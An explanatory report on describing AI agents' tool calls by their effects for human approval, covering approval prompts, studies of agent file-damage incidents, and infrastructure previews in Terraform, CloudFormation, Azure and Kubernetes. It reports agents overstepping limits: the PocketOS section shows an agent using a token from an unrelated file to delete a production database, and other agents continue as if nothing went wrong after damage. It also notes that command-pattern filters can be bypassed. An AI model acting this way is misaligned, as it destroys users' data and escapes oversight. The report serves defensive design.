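# Describing an AI agent's proposed actions by their effects

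## What it means to describe an action by its effects

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is one operation the agent asks to run, together with its arguments. It can be a shell command (a line of text that instructs the operating system), an edit to a file, or a request to an outside service's API (the interface through which programs give that service instructions). The model only produces text. A second program, the host application, finds the call in that text, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which programmers use to write and test software, are host applications. Research papers often call such a program a "harness". A single session can include hundreds of these rounds, and on a person's own computer the calls normally run with that person's access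 to files.

Before running a call, the host application may show an approval request, which asks the person to allow or refuse the call. How often these requests appear depends on the product and its settings. Cursor's documentation page *Run modes* describes one mode in which only actions on the user's list run without approval, another in which a classifier reviews calls that do not run in isolation from the real system, and a third in which every call runs automatically.

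An approval request can show the command or call, or it can show an effect description. An effect description is a statement of what an action would change, such as files deleted, people contacted, money moved, or resources replaced. The table compares the two for four invented cases.

| What the agent asks to run | What would change |
|---|---|
| Shell command: `rm -r reports/old` | Deletes 340 files, 12 of which exist nowhere else |
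| Send call: `send_email(to="all-staff")` | An email reaches 1,140 people, 35 of them outside the company |
| Payment call: `create_payout(amount=250000)` | Moves $2,500.00 from the company's account to a supplier |
| Configuration change: `storage_encrypted = true` | Destroys the database server and creates a new, empty one in its place |

To write the right-hand column from the left-hand one, someone would also need to know what is in the folder, who is on the mailing list, that this payment service uses amounts in cents, and that the cloud provider cannot change this setting on a running server. A program can often look these things up before it asks, but it can also look up the wrong thing or have nowhere to look.

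### Why the text of a command is not enough

Some tool calls show their effect. For example, when an agent edits a file through the host application's own editing tool, the call contains the new text. But Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a shell command can start other code, and the command may not show what that code does.

In their example, a user asks an agent to remove old build output, which the compiler can regenerate, and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a common way to do this. The `make` program reads the commands for each named step from a file in the project called the Makefile. In one project, the "clean" step deletes the folder `build/`, as the name suggests. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's recorded history. An approval request that showed the command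 would be identical in both projects, so even a careful reader couldn't tell them apart from it. The reader needs the Makefile, or a description of what running the command would do to this project.

So a command's effect also depends on the code it invokes and the state of the system when it runs. Wu and colleagues add that the effect alone does not determine the decision, since deleting the same files can be the task in one conversation and a disaster in another. The person still has to compare the effect with what they asked for.

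*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of the same mismatch. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.) One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and instead erased the user's home directory, because the shell treats an unescaped tilde as an abbreviation for that directory. An approval request for `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

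A command can also obscure a small effect. In a test by Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it was missing, made the replacement, and then searched the file for the old and new words. One line is enough to describe the effect: in the file `foo`, "hello" becomes "replaced".

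### A study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a public catalogue of security flaws. The reports concern 13 host applications, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They then analysed 100 reports by hand to define labels for impact and cause. An agent labelled all 290, so its labels could be compared with the manual ones on the first 100. The researchers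 reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions.

In 31 reports, one cause was an approval request that showed a command but not its effect on files. Automatic approval was a cause in 80 reports. A report can have several causes, and user review played a part in only 105, so at least six must involve both automatic approval and uninformative requests. In 52 reports, one cause was a filter that checked a command but not its effect on files. Host applications match command strings against patterns, more than a hundred of them in some products, to decide whether to allow the command, block it or ask the user. A rule against `rm` does not catch `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, which also delete files. Attackers have also chosen arguments that make a permitted command write to files.

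These numbers do not measure how likely an agent is to damage someone's files, because people post about disasters and few would post about an obscure approval request that did no harm. The numbers also weaken an overly simple case for effect descriptions. Clearer requests are directly relevant to the 31 reports, but under automatic approval nobody was reading the requests. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because frequent and uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but a tally of causes cannot establish it.

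The researchers also coded the consequences of the 207 incidents and exploits. Among reports that made clear whether the data was recovered, the loss was permanent in 40% (total in 23% and partial in 17%). Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, so its own account afterward is a poor substitute for describing an action's effects in advance.

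Leaks of secrets, such as passwords and access keys, made up 17% of the harmful operations, and backups can't reverse them. An effect description that covered only changes to files would miss the first step of a leak, because reading a file doesn't change it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the most direct account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated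 file and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Besides the address and the token, the request contained only the name of an operation, `volumeDelete`, and the identifier of a storage volume, beginning `3d2c42fb`. Nothing in the request indicated whether the volume belonged to the test version or the live one, or what was on it.

A one-line description of the effects could have read, "Deletes the volume that holds the live PocketOS database, and its backups, at once and with no undo." Railway could have supplied every part of that description. Its documentation, as Crane quotes it, warned that wiping a volume deletes all backups. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the API carried out deletions immediately, while the company's web dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse them.

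An alert reader could have spotted a problem from the bare request, because `volumeDelete` is a strange response to a credential problem in any environment. But a reader who thought the volume was a disposable part of the test version could have approved the request, and the identifier alone would not have corrected that mistake.

By Crane's account, nobody was asked to approve the deletion, so nobody could read either version and better wording could not have saved the database. He writes that Railway's API had no confirmation step, and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports him as saying that no confirmation request preceded the deletion. Cursor could also have asked for approval. According to Cursor's online documentation from soon after the incident, terminal commands need approval by default, users can switch on automatic approval,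 and a "Run Everything" mode skips all safety checks. Crane's post does not mention how PocketOS had configured this, so it is unclear whether a setting let the command through or a safeguard failed. He does mention written rules against destructive commands, but those were instructions to the model, and nothing enforced them.

The account of the damage changed within days. Crane wrote in the first post that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, but later told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway had recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The words "no undo" in the imagined line would therefore have been true for PocketOS but not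 for Railway. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard. Crane also writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, though he concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token.

### Why the command should stay visible

An effect description can be wrong in worse ways than that. Suppose Cursor had asked for approval and had let the agent write the description. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account is weak evidence of why it acted, but if this one was right, the description would have read "deletes a staging volume". That description would have been false, and more reassuring than the raw request. Anyone able to inspect the company's Railway account could still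 have caught the error by checking which volume the identifier in the request belonged to.

Descriptions based on observation are harder to manipulate, but they still have gaps. Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that first runs each command in isolation and reports what happened. They acknowledge that the report may not match later behaviour, because a command's effects can depend on the time, on chance or on its surroundings. Hostile code may also detect the trial run and avoid doing harm during it, and an attacker may spread one harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Caper's approver, itself a language model, receives the raw command along with the report, and its instructions warn that a trial run with no network traffic and no use of credentials does not prove a command safe. Every version of the approver that Wu and colleagues compared could see the command,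 so their results don't show how much worse the approver would do without it.

An expert can use the command to check the description. Someone who knows the shell can spot an unescaped `~` without relying on a summary, and can tell which script to read when a description seems to understate what the action does. The command is also what the host application will run, and sometimes a lasting permission attaches to it. When Codex asked to change one word in one file, the request included an option not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. An accurate description of that one edit would not have shown the user which other files Codex could then change without asking.

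## Which effects can be known before an action runs

An effect is the difference between a system's state after an action and the state it would have had at that moment without the action. Nobody can observe both states, so tools usually compare the system before and after the action. This comparison is accurate only if nothing else is changing the system. If customers place orders while an agent clears old records from a shop's database, the comparison would count the new orders as effects of the clean-up.

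An action's effect also depends on when you compare the outcomes with and without it. If an agent at 11 p.m. deletes a temporary file that the operating system would have cleared at midnight, the file is missing that evening because of the agent, but by the next morning the deletion has made no difference.

A command's output is a poor guide to its effect. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting `report.txt`. The deletion may print nothing useful, and someone may discover the change only when they later try to read the file and get an error.

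### Four sources of an effect description

A tool's author can declare an effect, for example by labelling the tool "destructive". A program can compute the effect from the request and the current state of the system. Two common forms are a dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it, and a plan, which lists the changes needed to bring a system to a requested state. The host application can observe the effect by running the action in a copy of the system. A language model can predict the effect.

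These sources have different weaknesses. A label is written before the arguments are known, so "destructive" can mean the loss of one file or of a thousand. A computed description can be wrong if the rules or the state used to compute it are wrong. Observation captures the behaviour of code that nobody has read, but only for one run in one environment. The Linux tool `try`, on which *ShellVis* (2026) builds, uses observation. It runs a command in a partial sandbox (an isolated environment), simulates the command's writes and shows them to the user before the real files change.

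Prediction is the easiest source to obtain because it needs no access to the system, but for the same reason it is the least constrained by facts. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) tested how well 16 models predict a computer's response to an agent's next action. A judge model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it on five qualities, including format and factual correctness. Out of 100, the best scores were about 59 for terminal commands, 70 for tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools) and 38 for web searches. Predictions scored lowest on factual correctness. Newer models may do better, but the scoring was also lenient. The judge accepted any plausible content for files that already existed, because the model had no access to them, whereas a plausible but invented file name in a list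 of deletions would be an error.

Wu and colleagues gave an automated approver either observed effects or effects that a model had predicted from the command and the files it referred to. With predicted effects, harm occurred in 3.9% of the dangerous test tasks, compared with 7.8% with observed effects. But the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of those tasks, compared with 1.0% with observed effects. They attribute the difference to the uncertainty that remains after a prediction.

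### When a program can compute an effect exactly

The effect of `rm notes.txt` is easy to know before it runs. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) explains that `rm` with no options removes the file if it exists, and fails if the path is missing or is a directory. A program that can read the folder can apply these rules to state the effect exactly.

A program can calculate an action's effects before the action runs when five conditions hold, any of which can fail. The program can see the relevant state, it can inspect the code or has reliable rules for it, and the outcome is deterministic. Nothing changes between the calculation and the execution, and the effect stays inside the system the program examined.

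Calls to outside services, databases and MCP servers change state that the agent cannot observe directly, as the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, once offered only a dry run on the user's own machine. That preview could mislead because the server fills in default values, merges changes in surprising ways, and calls extensions that can alter the request, as Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains. The developers therefore added a dry run on the server. When a program cannot check part of the state, the description should mark it "unknown". Long and colleagues' simulator follows this rule and does not treat a gap in its records as proof that a file is absent.

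*NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, distinguishes external commands from the script code that joins them together. A program can fully analyse the script code but often not the commands themselves. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program called `./tool`. The program deployed the project but also overwrote a source file, and nothing in the request or the command indicated that it would.

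Some effects can't be known in advance because they depend on chance. For example, a script might keep a random tenth of a folder's log files and delete the rest. Before it runs, a program can compute how many files the script will delete, but not which ones.

An action's effects can change between the preview and execution. A database statement that deletes orders more than 30 days old will match one set of rows at 11:55 p.m. and a larger set ten minutes later. If a person reads the preview before midnight and approves the action after midnight, the row count they read is out of date.

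Inspecting a system cannot show some effects outside it, such as who will forward an email after it is sent. A preview can also miss outside effects if it calls other programs. For example, a Kubernetes extension might write to a separate database even during a dry run. *KEP-576*, a Kubernetes design proposal, has each extension declare whether it handles dry runs correctly. Unless an extension declares that it does, the server rejects the dry run without calling it. The user then gets no preview, which is safer than an incomplete preview that isn't marked as incomplete.

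### Rice's theorem

Even when a program's code is open to inspection, analysis can fail to determine what the program will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general limit in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem applies to yes-or-no questions about what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

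No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. For any program that only does arithmetic, we can write a new program that runs the arithmetic to the end and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file if and only if the arithmetic finishes, so such a checker could also determine whether any given calculation ever finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it.

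A checker cannot cover all programs, always finish and always be right all at once, but it can do any two of these. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides, names two responses, restricted systems and conservative approximations. A restricted system covers only some programs. For example, a configuration file that only lists the servers a company wants has no loops that could run forever, so a tool can work through all of it. The same is true of a single operation with known rules, such as `rm notes.txt`.

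An approximate analysis can be wrong, but it can be designed to err in only one direction. Course notes from Georgia Tech call the results "one-sided" answers. For example, an analyser might list every file that a script could possibly delete, including some that it never will. Any file missing from that list is safe. Another analyser might list only the deletions it can prove will happen, so a file missing from its list may still be deleted.

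The theorem does not make the effects of any particular command unknowable, and it explains few of the surprises in agents' tool calls. The PocketOS deletion, for instance, was a single operation with documented behaviour.

### Static analysis of shell commands

Static analysis works out what a program can do from its text, without running it. The usual tool for shell scripts is ShellCheck, which looks for risky text patterns. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) presents SaSh, a system that follows what the script would do. SaSh uses symbolic execution, which means it steps through the script with placeholders for unknown values and splits the analysis into separate cases where the script branches. It uses a logic solver to check whether any case leads to harm.

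Their main example is a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, Valve's game store. Near the top, the script tried to enter the folder that held the updater and save that folder's path in a variable, `STEAMROOT`. More than 300 lines later, it ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` to empty the folder. If a user started the updater from inside its own folder, the first step failed and the variable stayed empty. The later command became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to change.

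SaSh analyzes both success and failure of the step that enters the folder. When it reaches `rm`, it applies a written specification of that command, marks the paths as deleted in its model of the file system, and checks whether any of them is critical. It found the bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds and gave no such warning about a corrected version.

SaSh found 115 of the 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts, while ShellCheck gave a related warning for 42. SaSh raised no false warnings on the corrected scripts. Lazarek and colleagues chose the kinds of misbehaviour SaSh looks for by reviewing these same scripts, so the result probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar ones. Better evidence comes from 44 open-source projects, where SaSh found 70 previously unknown bugs, although the number it missed is unknown. Maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes by the time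 of writing.

SaSh missed only one documented bug, which was in an installation script for Debian Linux. With a certain option, the script prints a list of packages and then deletes the folder that the user named. SaSh does not warn about this by default, because users often want to delete a folder they have named. Describing the effect is easier than finding the bug, since the description could just read "deletes the folder you named" and leave the person to object.

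In other respects, a full description of a script's effects is harder to produce than a bug report. SaSh treats commands it has no specification for as having no effect. It also follows most loops for only three iterations by default, and treats commands as successful unless the script tests for failure. These choices keep the analysis fast and reduce the number of warnings, but they would make a list of everything a script changes incomplete.

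People write SaSh's command specifications by hand. Caruca, a system by Lamprou and colleagues, automates that work. It uses a language model to turn a command's manual into a list of valid options, then runs the command in isolation with many combinations of options and files and records what changes. For `rm`, it generated 8,749,056 combinations. Its specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands. By default, it tries at most four options at a time. It also does not vary environment variables (settings that a command inherits from the session), so a command that behaves differently under an unusual setting would get an incomplete specification.

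### Missed effects and false alarms

A missed effect is a real effect that the description leaves out. A false alarm is a described effect that does not occur. Suppose a clean-up command would delete 20 files. The description lists 18 of them, along with 3 files that the command would leave alone, so there are 2 missed effects and 3 false alarms.

Recall is the share of real effects that the description includes, which is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of described effects that are real, which is 18 out of 21, or about 86%.

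Accuracy alone would hide the problem. If the folder holds 1,000 files, the description is right about 995 of them, or 99.5%. The description "deletes nothing" would be 98% accurate but have a recall of zero. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found the same pattern when seven models predicted which actions in recorded agent runs would break safety rules. Models could miss many of the risky actions and still have fairly high accuracy, because harmless actions were so common. For several models, recall dropped sharply when they had to predict beyond the next action.

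False alarms and missed effects have different consequences. A person who doubts a false alarm can open the file and check, and at worst refuses an action that was fine. When an effect is missing from the list, they have nothing to check, and the effects that are listed can make the description look complete. Models can make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent received a prediction of zero risk and carried out the action without further checks.

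That is a reason to prefer false alarms to misses, but only up to a point. The warning "May change any file you have access to" has perfect recall but is too broad to help anyone. Frequent false alarms also encourage habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly. Lazarek and colleagues accept some misses for a related reason. Almost any script could do damage in some contrived setting, so a tool that warned about every possibility would flag nearly every script.

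Percentages also give every effect equal weight. A prediction with 90% recall is inadequate if the two files it misses are the only copies of a company's accounts. It makes sense to tolerate more false alarms for permanent losses, and more misses for temporary files that a program can regenerate.

### How well common effects can be known

In the table below, "exact" means a description can give the true value if the five conditions hold. "Bounded" means it can give a limit the effect will not exceed. "Estimated" means it can give a figure that may be too high or too low. "Unknown" means no method gives a dependable answer in advance.

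| Effect | Best source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Files removed by a simple delete command | Computed: match the command's paths against the folder | Exact |
| Files changed by a script or build | Observed: run it in a copy and compare | Estimated for a later run; exact if the host application keeps the result of the trial run |
| Database rows deleted by one statement | Observed: run it in a transaction, count the rows and undo it | Exact |
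| Cloud resources replaced | Computed: the infrastructure tool's plan | Exact for the replacements the plan can determine |
| Money sent in a payment | Computed: the amount in the call, read with the service's currency rules | Exact, apart from fees set later |
| Monthly cost of a new server | Computed: the price list and expected use | Estimated |
| Addresses that receive an email | Computed: expand the mailing lists | Exact if the lists are visible |
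| People who gain access to a document | Computed: combine all the access rules | Bounded: who could open it, which may be more than who does |
| Secrets that a script could leak | Computed: the files it may read and the addresses it may contact | Bounded |
| Length of downtime | Predicted: the record of similar changes | Estimated |
| Other services that stop working | Computed: a map of which services depend on which | Estimated, because such maps have gaps |
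| A reader's reaction to a message | Predicted: a model's or a colleague's guess | Unknown |

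## Reading effects from infrastructure plans

Infrastructure as code means managing servers, databases and networks through text files. The files describe what should exist, such as one MySQL database of a certain size, and a tool works out the changes needed to what exists now. The best-known tool is Terraform, made by HashiCorp. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers CloudFormation, and Microsoft offers Bicep for its Azure cloud.

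Because the tool has to calculate the changes before making them, it can show them to someone first. When an agent edits one of these files, the host application can request a plan and use it to describe the edit's effects.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages (such as servers, databases and access rules) and their settings. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command first reads the current settings of those resources from the cloud provider, so that the record is up to date. It then compares the record with the configuration files and lists the actions that would make the resources match the files.

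Terraform builds a graph of which resources depend on which to put the actions in order. *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines* (Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo-sharing app that needs a storage bucket (a container for files) and a welcome file inside it. If the state file is empty, Terraform plans to create the bucket first, then the welcome file.

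In the output, `+` marks a resource that Terraform will create, `-` one it will destroy, and `~` one it will update in place. `-/+` marks a replacement, in which Terraform destroys the resource and then creates a new one. Terraform plans a replacement when it cannot change the setting on an existing resource.

The command's options affect how far someone can rely on the plan. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips the check with the cloud provider, and HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. With `-target`, the plan covers only the chosen resources and their dependencies. With `-replace`, Terraform plans to replace a resource even if the files haven't changed, so comparing the old and new files would not show the replacement. An agent that runs Terraform chooses these options, so it is safer for the host application to run the plan, using the same options as the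 command that will make the changes.

A host application sometimes has no plan to show. *Demo* (2026), a paper on a tool called tfdrift, describes a test on more than 150 Terraform workspaces, which are separately managed sets of resources. At first, 80% of them failed to produce a plan because the files that supply their variables were missing from the command. Once tfdrift found those files automatically, 85% succeeded. The host application has to distinguish a failed plan from an empty one. Terraform's `-detailed-exitcode` option helps by returning 0 for no changes, 1 for an error and 2 for changes.

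### One edited word that replaces a database

The documentation for Terraform's AWS plugin, in a copy published by OpenFabr, includes a sample database that runs MySQL version 5.7. Suppose an online shop based its live database on that sample. An agent then changes one word in the file, the value of `engine`, from "mysql" to "mariadb" (a database program descended from MySQL).

AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* names the engine as a property whose change makes CloudFormation replace the database. Terraform also replaces it. A shortened version of the plan would look like this:

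```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ engine  = "mysql" -> "mariadb"  # forces replacement
      ~ address = "shop.example.com" -> (known after apply)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Everything in this output is correct, and an experienced Terraform user would stop at "forces replacement". Someone else could read the last line as a fair exchange of one database for another. An approver needs something closer to this:

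"This plan deletes the live shop database, which holds 1.2 million orders, without taking a final snapshot. It then creates an empty database. The web shop and the reporting job use the shop database and will stop working properly until someone restores the data."

The plan supplies only part of that description.

| Part of the description | Where a program can find it |
|---|---|
| Deletes one database and creates another | The plan |
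| The database is the live one | A label on the resource, or the account it belongs to |
| It holds 1.2 million orders | A query to the database |
| There will be no final snapshot | The `skip_final_snapshot` setting in the state file |
| The web shop and the reporting job use it | Terraform's graph, for resources in the same configuration |
| They will stop working properly | An inference from the empty database |

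The snapshot setting is easy to miss because it does not appear among the changes. The sample in the documentation turns the final snapshot off, and the agent's edit does not change that. A program that writes the description therefore has to check some unchanged settings too. It also needs another source of information about services outside the configuration that use the database, which a later section covers.

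### Replacement in CloudFormation

CloudFormation calls its configuration file a template and its preview a change set. For each resource, the change set has a Replacement field, which can be true, false or conditional. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* (2026) shows how CloudFormation sets this field when someone changes three settings of a server at once. A new tag never requires replacement, a new server type requires it under some conditions, and a new login key always does. CloudFormation uses the most disruptive of these three results, so the field is true and the server would be replaced.

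If the login key had stayed the same, the result would have been conditional. The change set does not include the conditions, and AWS's *requiresRecreation* refers readers to that property's reference page for them. A program can look them up. If the program cannot determine whether the server will be replaced, the description should be "may replace the server", because omitting the replacement would be a missed effect.

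Counting the entries in a change set can also overstate the number of changes. When someone changes a parameter that a resource refers to, CloudFormation lists two entries for each affected setting. It labels one "static", meaning that the value is available before execution, and the other "dynamic", meaning that the value will be available only during execution. Both describe the same edit, and AWS advises readers to focus on the static entry.

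Some edits that look like tidying can cause a replacement. AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources* states that adding or removing a property that requires replacement triggers the update even if the actual value stays the same. A server's availability zone, the group of data centres it runs in, is one such property. If an agent writes a server's current zone into the template to make the file more explicit, CloudFormation could replace the server.

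CloudFormation usually creates the new resource first, points dependent resources to it, and then deletes the old one. A separate policy in the template determines whether CloudFormation deletes the old database, keeps it, or takes a snapshot of it. A "true" in the Replacement field can therefore mean that the data is gone or that it is still in the old database, so the description has to include the policy.

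### Values known only after apply

The Terraform plan shows the new database's address as `(known after apply)` because AWS assigns the address when it creates the database. Any resource that uses the address therefore has a setting whose value is unknown. If a change to that setting forces replacement, Terraform plans to replace that resource too, even though the value may turn out to be the same.

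Pulumi, a tool for describing infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, once produced many false alarms this way. In an example from Pulumi, someone edited a label on a cluster, a group of servers that work together. The preview listed the label change, but it also showed replacements for the cluster's pool of servers and for software running on them. Pulumi had no way to determine which of the cluster's other properties would change with the label, so it treated all of them as possible changes, including the cluster's location. A new location would have required a new pool of servers. Since version 2.12.0, the plugin for each cloud provider has been able to specify which properties an update can affect, which makes the previews more accurate.

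A description could use "will replace" when the tool has the new value and "may replace" when it doesn't, so that readers are less likely to get used to such false alarms.

### False reports and omissions in Azure's preview

Azure's preview, called what-if, prints some results with a warning that they may contain false positives. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* documents two common kinds. If a file leaves out a property that Azure sets by default, what-if can report that Azure will delete the property, although the deployment will set it again. If a file takes a value from another resource through the `reference` function, what-if always reports a change, because it compares the current value with the unevaluated expression. For example, it might compare `true` with an expression that will also evaluate to `true`.

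The omissions are more serious. What-if does not follow links to templates stored elsewhere, so it omits the resources in them. It also sometimes cannot determine a resource's identity before deployment, so it cannot analyse the resource. In rare cases, this removes a whole module (a group of resources defined together) from the results. Recent versions of Microsoft's command-line tools print a message when this happens, but some versions, such as 2.74.0 of the Azure tool, omit the same resources without any message.

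What-if also stops expanding nested templates after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and labels the remaining resources "Ignore". That label normally means that a resource exists, isn't in the file, and will stay as it is, but it can also mean that what-if didn't check the resource. A host application that turned every "Ignore" into "no change" would falsely reassure users about the largest deployments. If a preview has reached one of the limits, the application should show these resources as "not checked".

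The effect of omitting a resource from a template also depends on the deployment mode. In complete mode, which is available for Azure's older JSON templates, Azure deletes resources that are not in the template. Microsoft demonstrates this with an empty template. It contains no instruction to delete anything, but the preview correctly shows that deploying it will delete a virtual network.

### Drift

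Drift is a difference between the configuration and the real resources. People cause it when they change a setting by hand during an emergency, and automatic scaling causes it by adding or removing servers. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift with AI agents, adds that a provider's API, because of a bug or an inconsistency, can create a resource with missing or incorrect settings and report no error.

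An ordinary CloudFormation change set compares the new template with the previous one, so it can show the opposite of a change's real effect when there is drift (changes made outside the template). In an example from AWS, a team sets a function (a small program that AWS runs on request) to use 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises it by hand to 512 MB. Later, a developer who does not know about this sets the template to 256 MB. The change set shows an increase from 128 to 256 MB, but the change would halve the function's actual memory and could bring the outage back.

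Terraform would catch this by default, because it checks the function's real settings before comparing them with the files. CloudFormation gained a similar check in November 2025, when AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which compare the new template, the previous one and the actual resources. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, the comparison relies on the previous template for passwords and other values that CloudFormation cannot read back, and for resource types that do not support the check, such as one that manages database connections. A field called BeforeValueFrom shows which source CloudFormation used for the old value. A careful description would state that source, for example as "256 MB, up from 128 MB in the last template; current value not checked".

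Executing a drift-aware change set brings drifted resources back in line with the template, including resources the developer didn't edit. An approver may therefore see that a request meant to change something else would also undo someone's emergency fix.

Neither Terraform nor CloudFormation looks for resources outside its own records. If a colleague set up a server by hand and connected it to the shop's database, the server would not appear in the plan to replace that database.

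Checking the real settings causes false alarms. IBM's *Terraform continuously detecting changes to hidden link tags* describes a tag that Azure automatically adds to certain resources. The tag isn't in the configuration, so Terraform proposes to remove it every time. In the tfdrift test, the researchers introduced 62 differences, including 34 from automatic scaling and 8 that affected security. A plain Terraform plan reported all 62. Some plugins hide expected differences. For example, when a database can expand its own storage, the AWS plugin hides the resulting size difference.

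### Kubernetes dry runs

Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, also works from descriptions of a desired state. A user submits an object, such as a request for three copies of a program. In a server-side dry run, the server processes the object much as it would in a real request but does not save it, as Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains.

Admission webhooks, the extensions that must declare whether they handle dry runs correctly, do so in a `sideEffects` field. According to the text of the Kubernetes API, reproduced by Materialize, current versions accept two values. "None" means the webhook has no side effects, and "NoneOnDryRun" means it suppresses them during a dry run. Older webhooks could also use "Some" or "Unknown".

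A user's post on Elastic's forum, *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, shows the effect of "Unknown". ECK is Elastic's software for running its search engine on Kubernetes. Its webhooks had the value "Unknown", so Kubernetes refused the dry run. Falsely declaring "None" is more dangerous, because Kubernetes will then call the webhook during the dry run. If the webhook writes to a database, the preview will change the database.

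Even when every declaration is accurate, a dry run covers only the first stage of a change. After Kubernetes saves an object, other programs called controllers act on it, and a dry run ends before they start. For example, deleting a namespace (a named group of objects) deletes everything in it, but the dry run prints only one line, with the namespace's name and the word "deleted". The host application would have to list the namespace's contents separately to describe the effect.

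### Code and data that the plan leaves out

Infrastructure tools also let people add ordinary code to the list of resources. Terraform has provisioners, which are scripts that run when it creates or destroys a resource. It also has actions, one of which calls a function stored on AWS. A plan can show that Terraform will call the function, but not what the function will do. An Azure template can include a deployment script, which according to Microsoft can be any PowerShell or bash script. CloudFormation has custom resources, which run the customer's own code.

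For any of these, the plan is only as informative as a bare command. The description should mark the script's effects as unknown, or the host application should analyse the script another way. Pulumi adds a further complication because its configuration is a program that it runs to produce the preview. If an agent has written code there that sends a file to an outside address, the program may send the file before anyone sees an approval request.

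Plans also leave out most of the data inside a resource. The plan to delete a database looks much the same whether the database holds ten rows or ten million. According to AWS's *Validate stack deployments*, CloudFormation does check whether a storage bucket it is about to delete is empty, but the purpose is to predict failure. AWS refuses to delete a bucket that isn't empty, so CloudFormation warns that the deployment may fail. An agent could clear that warning by emptying the bucket first, but this would destroy the data and would need its own approval request.

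### Plans that succeed and then fail

A plan can also list changes that the cloud provider will refuse to make. The agent may lack permission to make them, since producing a Terraform plan generally requires only read permission. The company may also have reached its quota, the provider's limit on how many resources of a type it can have. CloudFormation now checks some quotas when it creates a change set, and Azure's what-if checks permissions by default. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* still warns that a change set does not guarantee a successful update.

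Providers also have many rules about which settings work together. On Azure, for instance, a virtual server and its network card must be in the same region. Terraform accepts a file that puts them in different regions, and the error appears only during deployment. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) presents Zodiac, a tool for finding such rules. Zodiac looked for patterns in public Terraform projects, then tested each candidate rule by deploying two similar programs on Azure, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. After the researchers removed some false rules, 510 remained.

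Qiu and colleagues recorded when the errors appeared in the programs that broke a rule:

| When the error appeared | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| In the plugin's own checks, before it sent a request to Azure | 9.00% |
| When Terraform compared its files with Azure just before creating the resource | 5.84% |
| When Terraform sent the request to create the resource | 74.94% |
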